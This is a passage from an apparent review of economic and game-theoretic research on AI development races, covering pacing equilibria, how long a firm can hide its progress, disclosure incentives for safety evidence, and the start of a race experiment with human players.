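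*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical number of firms above which companies race to achieve artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose by achieving it. With fewer firms, they expect to gain. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

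Competition can make firms either rush or hold back. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy a risky technology. They find a race to the bottom when moving first brings an advantage, and this becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own, and then too few of them enter. This second result depends on outsiders being able to see how the experiments turned out. If the pioneer can hide a bad result, the other firms learn much less by waiting.

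### When fear of disaster makes restraint selfish

Commentators often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view and argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest.

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 6 if both show restraint and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does (10 against 6 if the other holds back, 5 against 2 if it races). Now suppose that if one or both race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A lone racer's expected payoff falls to 5, less than the 6 it would get by holding back, so restraint is in a developer's own interest if the other is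 also restrained. If the other races, however, racing still has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 against 1.

Pessimists build on that last comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players race however large the catastrophe would be, contrary to the intuition that a large enough one must deter them. In the example, if the rival is going to race anyway and the risk is 50% in either case, a worse disaster lowers the value of racing and holding back by the same amount, so the choice between them does not change, even if the disaster is extinction.

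But the risk of disaster may depend on how many developers race. Suppose it is 50% with one racer and 85% with two, since two companies cutting corners create more chances for disaster. Racing against a racer then yields 0.75 while restraint still yields 1, so restraint is the best choice whatever the other developer does. The best choice therefore depends less on the size of the disaster than both camps tend to assume, and more on whether one developer's restraint reduces the risk while the other keeps racing.

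It also matters whether one side's restraint encourages restraint in the other. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A payoff table cannot represent one side's influence on the other, because both sides choose once and at the same time. A model can represent that influence only if it lets the players observe each other and react.

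### Racing and pacing as a continuing choice

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed *g*.

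There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ. (At a hazard of 0.10, one unit of time above the threshold carries a chance of disaster of about 9.5%.) The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold, but the arithmetic is simpler if it is constant. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *A*′ earns profit at the rate

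exp(α*A* − β*A*′).

A developer's progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. The developer discounts future profits at rate *r*.

For illustration, let α = 0.4, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2. These values do not come from any real company.

If the firms start level at the threshold and both pace, each firm's profit grows at *g*(α − β) = 0.05. The total discounted value, per unit of current profit, is

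1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/0.15, or about 6.67.

If both race, profits grow twice as fast, at α − β = 0.1, but the hazard works like an additional discount on the future. The value is

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

This comes to 5 at a hazard of 0.10 and about 7.14 at a hazard of 0.04. The two firms prefer to pace together if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both get by racing, which is 0.05 here. Below this threshold, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm can secure at least the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever the other does.

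The cutoff is higher for a firm whose rival will race regardless. Suppose the firm has a small lead and is at the threshold, so for the moment it alone decides whether the frontier becomes dangerous. If it paces instead of racing, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α = 0.20 and avoids the hazard λ. The calculation uses the full α rather than α − β because the rival's progress will be the same either way. If λ is above 0.20, a brief slowdown is worthwhile even though the rival will use it to catch up.

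Between 0.05 and 0.20, both racing and pacing are equilibria. A firm that expects its rival to race does best to race, and one that expects its rival to pace can do best by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example with different parameters and a hazard that rises with distance. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival draws level, so it races, even though the difference is only about 1.5%. If it expected the rival to start pacing after catching up, slowing down would be better.

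Firms can pace even if one starts ahead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a follower always races to catch up, and the leader stops to let it do so, sometimes after a last sprint. The leader accepts losing its advantage because the two can then pace together. But it waits only if safety is not too far behind capability. If the gap is wide enough, a pause would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leader prefers to keep racing. If the industry leaves pacing until late, the equilibrium may therefore no longer include it.

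Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, although patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but it reduces the advantage of racing by more, because it lets a firm at the threshold grow faster without taking any risk.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag *L*. A firm's new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival only after *L* units of time. Both firms have been pacing, and each keeps pacing as long as everything it can see about its rival is consistent with pacing. Otherwise, it races forever.

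Suppose one firm secretly speeds up at time 0. Its first faster model comes out at time *L*, and the rival notices and starts to race. The rival's faster models also take *L* to appear, so from *L* to 2*L* the models the cheat sells improve faster than the rival's. By time 2*L* the cheat leads by (1 − *g*)*L*, and the lead is permanent because neither firm can exceed full speed. But the cheat has also brought the hazard on itself and everyone else.

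The value of cheating, *B*(*L*), has one part for the stretch before the rival's response takes effect and another for the race that follows. With a constant hazard,

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*t*) d*t* + exp(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫ exp(−(*r* − α + β + λ)*t*) d*t*,

where the second integral runs from *L* to infinity. Pacing survives if *B*(*L*) is no greater than the value of pacing, 6.67.

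At a hazard of 0.10 the exponents are −0.05*t* and −0.2*t*, and the expression reduces to

*B*(*L*) = 20 − 15 exp(−0.05*L*).

With no lag this equals 5, so a firm does better not to cheat. It rises with *L* and reaches 6.67 when exp(−0.05*L*) = 0.889, at *L* ≈ 2.36. Fudenberg and Koh call this critical lag *L*\*. A firm that hid its progress for that long would build a lead of about 1.18 units of capability. When the rival responded, the cheating firm's profit would be about 60% higher than if it had kept pacing, and the rival's would be about 30% lower.

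At a hazard of 0.06, *B*(*L*) = 100 − 93.75 exp(−0.01*L*), and cheating becomes worthwhile at a lag of about 0.45. The firms still prefer pacing together to racing together, but by so little that a short head start outweighs the difference. The same calculation covers other hazards:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | None |
| 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 2.36 |
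| 0.15 | 5.88 |
| 0.19 | 14.6 |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

These figures are illustrative, and the time unit has no fixed length in months. The pattern comes from Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4. When the hazard is low, no amount of openness sustains pacing, because both firms would rather race. When it is high, pacing survives at any lag, because even a firm that its rival never caught would lose more from the danger than it gained from its lead. Openness makes a difference only at intermediate hazards. At a hazard of 0.10, for instance, reducing the lag from 3 units to 2 would make pacing possible, but reducing it from 6 to 3 would not.

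Openness makes pacing possible but is not enough to bring it about, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and hazard, even when racing is disastrous for both firms. When two equally advanced firms are racing, neither can make the world safer by stopping alone, because the other keeps advancing the frontier. Someone still has to move both firms from racing to pacing. The CEOs' public support for pacing in September 2026 might help, if each CEO believes the others.

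Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting internal progress before release. By their account, a firm can even benefit from committing to such reports. The firm gives up its own chance to cheat, but it fears cheating by its rival, and a rival that can see it pacing has a reason to pace as well. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also examines how the speed of monitoring affects a race, in a setting where a firm that stops cannot start again.

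### Why openness hurts in one model and helps in the other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once. Learning about a rival beforehand can only help a team choose the level that gives it the best chance of coming out ahead, which leads it to take more risk. The teams cannot promise to be careful if their rivals are, because they have no later chance to keep the promise or punish a breach. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always have that later chance. A firm that speeds up will meet a response, and the sooner its rival can see this, the less the firm gains before the response arrives.

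The models also differ in what competitors learn about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong a rival is, which nobody can change, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn how a rival is behaving. A company can use information about a rival's strength to judge whether the race is close, and information about its behaviour to decide whether to keep restraining itself. A real disclosure usually contains some of both. If a company announces that its internal model is a year ahead of anything on the market, rivals learn that they are behind, which may prompt them to try to catch up, and also that the company has not been holding back its development.

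Outside the simplest model, even knowing how strong each company is has mixed effects. A company that overestimates its rival takes risks it would avoid if it knew the truth, and one that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up, which leaves the leader free to be careful. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* again compares unknown, private and public capabilities, and also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. News that two companies are almost level gives them more reason to cut corners when a small lead wins everything than when it is worth little, so anyone designing a disclosure rule should consider how decisive the race is.

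A third kind of openness is to publish the research itself, so that rivals can use it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. They go faster than they would under a common rule because each wants to arrive first and win the commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, both incentives would disappear if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance its rivals' AI as much as its own, so it would bear all the danger it added. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

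In Gan's main case, racing companies take 18 months to go from automating programmers' work to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition to match that speed, so the model explains an assumed race rather than predicting one. Real open-source releases fall short of the ideal in the model, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. The result still gives some formal support to the "total research transparency" of *AI 2040*, which rests on the similar idea that sharing algorithms removes the reason to race.

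Gan is much less hopeful about audits. Five leading AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits in September 2026, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord sets no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that an observer inside a company can help sustain pacing. One reason for the difference is that audits of safety controls need not reveal how fast a company is progressing. The other is that Gan's companies fix their research shares permanently, so they cannot speed up in response to a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, observation is useful because firms can threaten to do so. An audit that reported speed to competitors might therefore do more to slow the race than Gan's result implies,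 if the companies reacted to it.

Real companies' situation may be closer to a single choice or to a series of choices, probably depending on how fast AI is improving. Over several years and many model releases, companies can see what their rivals do and respond. If the decisive period lasts only a few months, with internal models advancing faster than outsiders can check them, companies may have time for only one decision, and the 2013 model would be the better guide.

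### What the models leave out

Each company in these models is a single decision-maker. It has no committee that can split 6–4 and no employees who might leak a memo, resign or join a competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leak would in effect shorten the lag, so a company that expected one would have less to gain from cheating. A crackdown on whistleblowers, like OpenBrain's, would lengthen the lag.

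These models include government, if at all, only as a rule that somebody could impose. Governments in them don't fund a favoured company, seize one, or lose an election over job losses. A president who told a company to go faster for national security would change its payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government cares about more than profit, and its rival may be harder to observe than a nearby company.

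Fudenberg and Koh's model also treats motives narrowly. Its firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. That is right if concern for the world makes a company cautious, but Cowen's executives conclude from that concern that they must win.

Fudenberg and Koh also make the strong assumption that a model poses no risk during the deployment lag, before its release. Stix and colleagues consider the opposite case in their account of internal deployment, where the most dangerous period comes while the model is still inside the company. In that case, a company that cheats faces a risk earlier than the calculation of *L*\* allows, which makes cheating less attractive if the company understands the risk. The public may also be in danger before anyone can respond.

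In the model, rivals also see exactly what a firm has done once the lag has passed, so a firm can delay disclosure but cannot mislead them afterwards. Real rivals see benchmark scores, marketing and vague phrases such as "not yet by a factor of 2", and may mistake honest progress for cheating. If firms respond to any sign of cheating by racing permanently, one such mistake would end the restraint.

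Perhaps the most serious omission is disagreement about risk, since both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard. Suppose, with the illustrative values used above, that one company believes the hazard is 0.10 and the other believes it is 0.04. The first would be willing to pace at any lag up to 2.36, but the second would rather race even if both could see everything. More openness about progress would not help, because they disagree about how dangerous the AI models are. If the first company has test results that justify its higher figure, it could try to persuade the other by publishing them, though doing so might also reveal how capable its models have become.

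## When a developer reveals a danger: models of disclosure

A company with evidence that its technology is dangerous can keep that evidence private or publish it, perhaps hoping that rivals will slow down. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly by asking what sellers tell buyers about their products. In their best-known result, a self-interested seller reveals everything it knows, even though no law requires it to. The result depends on several conditions, and frontier AI developers rarely meet all of them.

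### Why a seller might reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller whose boxes hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can print the exact number on a box, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or print nothing, but cannot lie. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

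The argument carries over to AI safety if a test gives every model a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5, all five scores are equally common, and customers prefer safer models. If every developer kept its score secret, customers would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 1 or a 2 would therefore gain by publishing. The remaining scores average 4, so a developer with a 3 would then gain by publishing too, followed by one with a 4. Only developers with a 5 have no reason to publish, so customers can infer that any developer that stays silent has a 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

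Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest incentive to mislead. In this model, the seller still discloses everything if lying is banned, even without a duty to disclose.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several findings and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything held back is unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything. Milgrom points out that this requires the buyer to be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer can take in only a few findings, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Someone reading ten test results that a developer chose from several hundred could sensibly assume that the others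 are no better than the worst of the ten.

The audience also has to be suspicious. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* examines a market in which a small fraction of consumers naively buy as if every product were very safe. It finds that these consumers raise the profits of safer and less safe companies alike and weaken the incentive to disclose. Most people who use a chatbot have probably never read its maker's safety reports, so most of the suspicion has to come from regulators, investors and business customers.

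### When the evidence may not exist

Customers in the risk-score example know that every developer has a score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

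A short calculation turns this into a withholding rate. Let safety scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher scores safer, and let *p* be the chance that a developer has a score at all. The developer wants outsiders to expect the highest score possible, so it publishes any score above some cutoff and hides the rest. At the cutoff, publishing and silence must leave the same impression, which means that the cutoff equals the average score of all silent developers, including those that never ran the test. Solving for it gives

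cutoff = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If the lowest fifth of scores count as dangerous, the results are:

| Chance that the developer has a score | Scores it hides | Withholding rate for dangerous scores | Chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Lowest 44% | 100% | 25% |
| 75% | Lowest 33% | 100% | 40% |
| 96% | Lowest 17% | 83% | 84% |
| 99% | Lowest 9% | 45% | 92% |

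In this model, developers hide every dangerous score until outsiders are about 94% sure that a score exists. A rule that raised the share of tested AI models from 36% to 75% would therefore not reveal any dangers, though it would make outsiders more suspicious of developers who stay silent. Making outsiders nearly certain that a test was run has a much larger effect, which is a reason to want a public list of the tests each developer has run, even without the results.

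Inconclusive tests, like missing ones, can help a developer hide bad news. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows that a product is good says so, while one who knows that it is bad keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell that seller from one whose test gave no clear answer. Inconclusive tests may be a bigger problem in AI than missing ones, since METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be read in several ways.

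Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure is also incomplete if it has a cost, such as giving competitors useful information. Suppose that every developer has a safety score and that publishing it costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the same scale. Developers then hide scores below 0.2, so every dangerous result stays private. Outsiders know that every silent developer has a dangerous result, but they cannot distinguish a score of 0.19 from one of 0.01, which may matter a great deal if the danger is catastrophic.

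### Claims nobody can check

Unravelling requires evidence that the audience can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which can be verified, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to test. A developer's claim that its model is "safe" is also too vague to test.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of such claims in 1982. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener knows that their interests differ. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the developer wants the regulator to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth. The regulator cannot trust an exact number, because the developer would understate it. But the developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then estimates 0.35 if it hears "below" and 0.85 if it hears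 "above". A developer whose true figure is 0.7 wants the regulator to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with higher or lower figures prefer the estimate that the true answer produces.

When the difference in interests is 0.05, three categories are possible. At 0.25 or more, the regulator should ignore what the developer says. Vague language is therefore not always evasive. If nobody can check a statement, a coarse category may be the most precise claim a listener could believe, and an exact figure from the same company would deserve less trust.

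Grossman suggests that a seller whose product's quality is hard to verify can offer a warranty against something easy to observe. A car maker cannot prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should distrust a manufacturer that refuses. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for damage. This promise would be persuasive for ordinary faults, but not for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the company's assets.

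### How a warning can speed up a rival

In 1990, Alfred Wagenhofer modelled a company whose reports reach both investors and a rival that may act against it. Companies with quite different news may then all stay silent. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies this idea to AI, with the two audiences being a competing developer and the defenders who can protect the public, for example by patching software.

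In Ding's numerical example, developer A has a 20% chance of finding verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage. Advanced research is more likely to uncover a danger, so A is at that stage in 70% of the cases where it finds one and 10% of the cases where it doesn't. If A finds a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the danger but gives no direct information about A's progress. Preparing it reduces A's payoff by an amount that only A knows, with all values from 0 to 12 equally likely.

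Developer B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up. Speeding up gives B a payoff of 10 if A is advanced and 0 otherwise, minus 3 in either case. If the danger is real, speeding up also brings an expected loss of 3 from a possible accident. After a warning, B gains by speeding up only if A is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Without any news, B would expect to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule.

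A gains *b* from a warning, which includes the benefit of a lower accident risk and any reward an outside body pays for reporting. Pursuit by B reduces A's payoff by 3 if A is advanced, because A then has a valuable lead to lose, and by 1 otherwise. If B pursues with probability *x*, an advanced developer reports when its preparation cost is at most *b* − 3*x*, and any other developer reports when its preparation cost is at most *b* − *x*.

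With a return of 4, if B never pursued, both kinds of developer would report a third of the dangers they found. Advanced developers would then send 70% of warnings, so B would want to pursue. If B always pursued, advanced developers would report only 8% of the dangers they found and the others 25%. Fewer than half of warnings would then come from advanced developers, too few to make pursuit worthwhile. In equilibrium, B pursues after 60.61% of warnings, advanced developers report 18.18% of the dangers they find, and the others report 28.28%. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced developers, which leaves B indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

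Every warning in the model is true, and B believes them all. Advanced developers still withhold about 82% of their dangerous findings, compared with 72% for other developers, because they lose more from a rival's pursuit.

A warning reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, and pursuit adds 4. Ding also considers larger and smaller returns, and a confidential channel through which A can inform defenders without B finding out:

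| Arrangement | Advanced developers reporting | Others reporting | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public only, no outside reward (*b* = 0.75) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| Public only, best reward (*b* = 2.475) | 11.25% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| Public only, *b* = 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| Public only, *b* = 7 | 33.33% | 50% | 100% | +0.0767 |
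| Public and confidential, *b* = 4 | 31.25% | 32.64% | 8.33% | −0.1593 |

These figures come from a model with invented values. Even within the model, the changes are small because the accident probability without warnings is 3.6%. They are also sensitive to assumptions. If 60% of dangerous findings came from advanced developers instead of 70%, B would never pursue, and public warnings at a return of 4 would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, about eight times as much.

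The pattern for rewards is more informative than the figures. A moderate reward draws out warnings that developers would otherwise withhold. A larger one draws out still more, but it also makes each warning more likely to provoke pursuit, and above a return of 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. When the return rises from 2.475 to 4, the safety benefit shrinks, but an official might easily miss this because the number of warnings grows by more than half, all of them are true, and the share from advanced developers stays at 60%.

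### Why unrewarded warnings are safe in the model

In Ding's model, A's voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if A receives no outside reward. A has to pay to issue a warning and may lose part of its lead, so it warns only if it expects the warning to remove more accident risk than it creates through pursuit.

This guarantee holds even if A bears only a small share of the loss from an accident, provided that the share is the same for the accident a warning might prevent and the accident pursuit might cause. It fails if a warning protects A's own customers while pursuit endangers other people whose losses A ignores. It also depends on A judging both effects correctly. It covers only the warnings that developers choose to give, and in the example they warn of about 4% of the dangers they find.

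Ding's example of the problem is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If Altman was right, the publicity rewarded Anthropic for warning, so the guarantee for unrewarded warnings would not apply.

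A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cyber defence, which had been running since February. Ding cautions that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Even if it did, giving more defenders access would not be the dangerous kind of pursuit. Anthropic had also published summaries of benchmark results, so its rivals could learn about its progress directly. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of others' progress in general. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

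Bad news can also slow competitors down. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events involving medical devices. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because companies responded to information about competitors' products. In Ding's terms, these reports probably confirmed a hazard without revealing much about any company's technical lead. A warning about an AI ability that no other developer has would reveal more about the developer's lead. Even then, as Ding notes, a rival that thought it could not overcome the lead would have less reason to invest.

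### Public and confidential channels

The confidential channel in Ding's example reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and returns 3.75 to A instead of 4. An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids the risk of losing 3 if B pursues. If the chance of pursuit after a public warning were above 0.25/3, or 8.33%, every advanced developer would choose the confidential channel. Only less advanced developers would then warn publicly, and B would have no reason to pursue, so the chance of pursuit can't stay above 8.33% and settles at exactly that level.

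Only about a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel, but its existence makes public warnings safer for everyone. About four fifths of the fall in accident risk comes from public warnings, which are now more frequent and rarely provoke a response. If an outside body pays a generous reward that is the same for either kind of report, the difference between the two returns stays the same, and pursuit does not increase.

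By the same formulas, if a law made developers publish every danger they found, 70% of reports would come from advanced developers, B would always pursue, and accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead required confidential reports to defenders, the risk would fall by 0.4 points. Both calculations assume that developers test as much as before and that confidential reports never leak. They also leave out other benefits of publicity, such as letting legislators and voters judge whether defenders are doing enough about a reported danger. Ding recommends pairing voluntary public warnings with compulsory confidential test records, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator, so that someone can see what developers withhold.

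Attackers also read warnings about software flaws. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a contest in which an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The patch can show attackers where the flaw was. If both sides get the same new AI model, the defender still has more steps to complete. Keeping the model from everyone gives the defender no advantage either, and the defender does best if it receives the model first.

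Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had this kind of head start. According to Landolt and colleagues, it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the system's public release. Their model's calibration is weaker evidence, since it relies on AI systems' estimates of what successive AI models can do. But the order of the steps also matters for Ding's model, which assumes that defenders act on a warning at once. If defenders need months to patch a vulnerability and attackers need days to exploit it, a public warning may do much less good than Ding assumes, and a confidential one may do more.

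### The choice not to look

Ding fixes the chance that A finds a danger, but a real developer decides how hard to look. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) show that, for a given amount of information, consumers are better off if companies must reveal it. But companies acquire more information if they can keep unfavourable results to themselves, and this can outweigh the benefit of mandatory disclosure. In the published version, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) warn that a duty to disclose could be self-defeating, because it could leave companies with little to disclose.

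Suppose a developer's model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The model is worth 100 to the developer if outsiders know it is safe, nothing if they believe it is dangerous, and 80 if they know that nobody has tested it. A test costs 10. If the developer must disclose the result, testing has an 80% chance of bringing in 100, which averages 80, or 70 after the cost of the test. The developer would get 80 without testing, so it does better not to test.

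Now suppose that the developer can keep quiet about bad results and that outsiders cannot see whether it has run a test. If they assumed that it had not, a secret test would be worth 86 on average, because the developer could publish a good result and stay silent about a bad one. Outsiders who understood that the developer would therefore test would treat silence as a sign of danger, and staying silent would be worth nothing. The developer would still have to test to show that its model was safe, and would end up with 70. It would prefer to promise never to test, but nobody would believe the promise.

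*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds the same temptation in a more general model, and concludes that the audience is never worse off when evidence-gathering is secret. This is a problem for the proposal to publish a list of tests. Such a list makes it harder to hide a bad result, but being able to hide one was what made testing attractive. In the example, a developer whose tests were all visible would go back to not testing. A regulator can avoid this by also requiring the tests, but it then has to specify what counts as an adequate test, which is difficult when the dangers are new.

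Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a company that risks a fine if it conceals what it has found. Stricter enforcement makes the company report less selectively but also search less for information. But penalties do not always have this drawback. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) studies managers who receive news at random times between compulsory reports and may have to compensate shareholders if they delay bad news. When the legal standards are neither too strict nor too lenient, such penalties move companies from sparing to candid disclosure.

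Liability for the harm itself can change the incentives more fundamentally. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes even if it was not careless, Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Customers who expect full compensation do not mind the risk, so the company gains nothing by hiding it. Under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it was careless, the two kinds of disclosure still have different effects. Friehe and Schulte's *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* uses a related model and finds that a company may look for too little information if it is not fully liable, but can also look for too much. No AI developer could pay in full for a catastrophe, so even strict liability would leave developers some reason not to look for dangers.

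In 2026 Friehe and Schulte revisited the comparison between compulsory and voluntary disclosure, examining how the effect on testing depends on whether outsiders can observe the tests, on liability, and on how closely the risks of different products are related. Related risks are especially relevant to AI because companies build their models by similar methods, so a danger in one is likely to exist in others. A developer that tests its model and publishes the results gives competitors free information about their own models, and may reveal a problem that hurts sales across the industry. Either effect could discourage testing, though a competitor that receives an early warning may run tests it would have skipped.

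The example leaves out some reasons real developers have to test their systems. A company can often fix a dangerous flaw it knows about, and it may fear an accident more than a bad test result. The example is more realistic for tests that are likely to produce only bad news, such as a search for a flaw the company would not know how to fix.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

Grossman's seller meets each buyer once, but AI developers deal with the same regulators, customers and evaluators for years. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's classic model of reputation, in which sellers maintain high quality because they expect future prices above their costs. The same reasoning can apply to candour. A company that outsiders trust can charge more or face less intrusive supervision, and it would lose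 this advantage if they caught it hiding something.

Whether the threat of losing a reputation for candour deters a company from hiding a danger depends on the chance of exposure and how much future profit matters to the company. Suppose that hiding the danger would earn the company 10 immediately, that a reputation for candour is worth 1 in every later quarter, and that the company values profit in each quarter at 95% of the same profit one quarter earlier. The reputation is worth 19 in total, so candour is more profitable if the chance of prompt exposure is above 10/19, or about 53%. The chance may well be lower for a danger that causes no accident and that only a few employees know about.

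Repeated releases can also help outsiders detect withholding that no single release would reveal. In the earlier calculation based on Dye's idea, a developer with a 75% chance of having a test result publishes one for only half of its models. Over 40 releases, outsiders would expect about 30 results and see about 20. They could tell that the developer was hiding something, though not which models had failed. This method needs many comparable releases and a good estimate of how often the company tests, but frontier developers release only a few major models a year and change their tests as the models improve.

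Reputation gives a company the least reason to disclose a danger when the company expects the competition to end soon. If the company in the example considers only the next four quarters, its reputation is worth about 3.5, and it does better by hiding the danger even if exposure is certain. A developer that expects to build superintelligence within a year may reason this way, because it will not need its customers' trust for long.

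## Experiments and simulation games with people and AI models as developers

Game-theoretic models show what a company would do if it calculated its best move. People don't always do this, so researchers have begun to study how volunteers and AI models behave when they play the role of competing developers. The results so far are mostly about speed and caution. Few of the games give players anything to conceal, so they provide little evidence about honesty.

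### One round of a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which each player was a company racing one anonymous rival to develop a technology. The experiment recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out, and 340 finished. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their decisions. The game counted earnings in points, with 100 points worth £2.

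In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore earns a player more points immediately, whatever the rival chooses. The players then see each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

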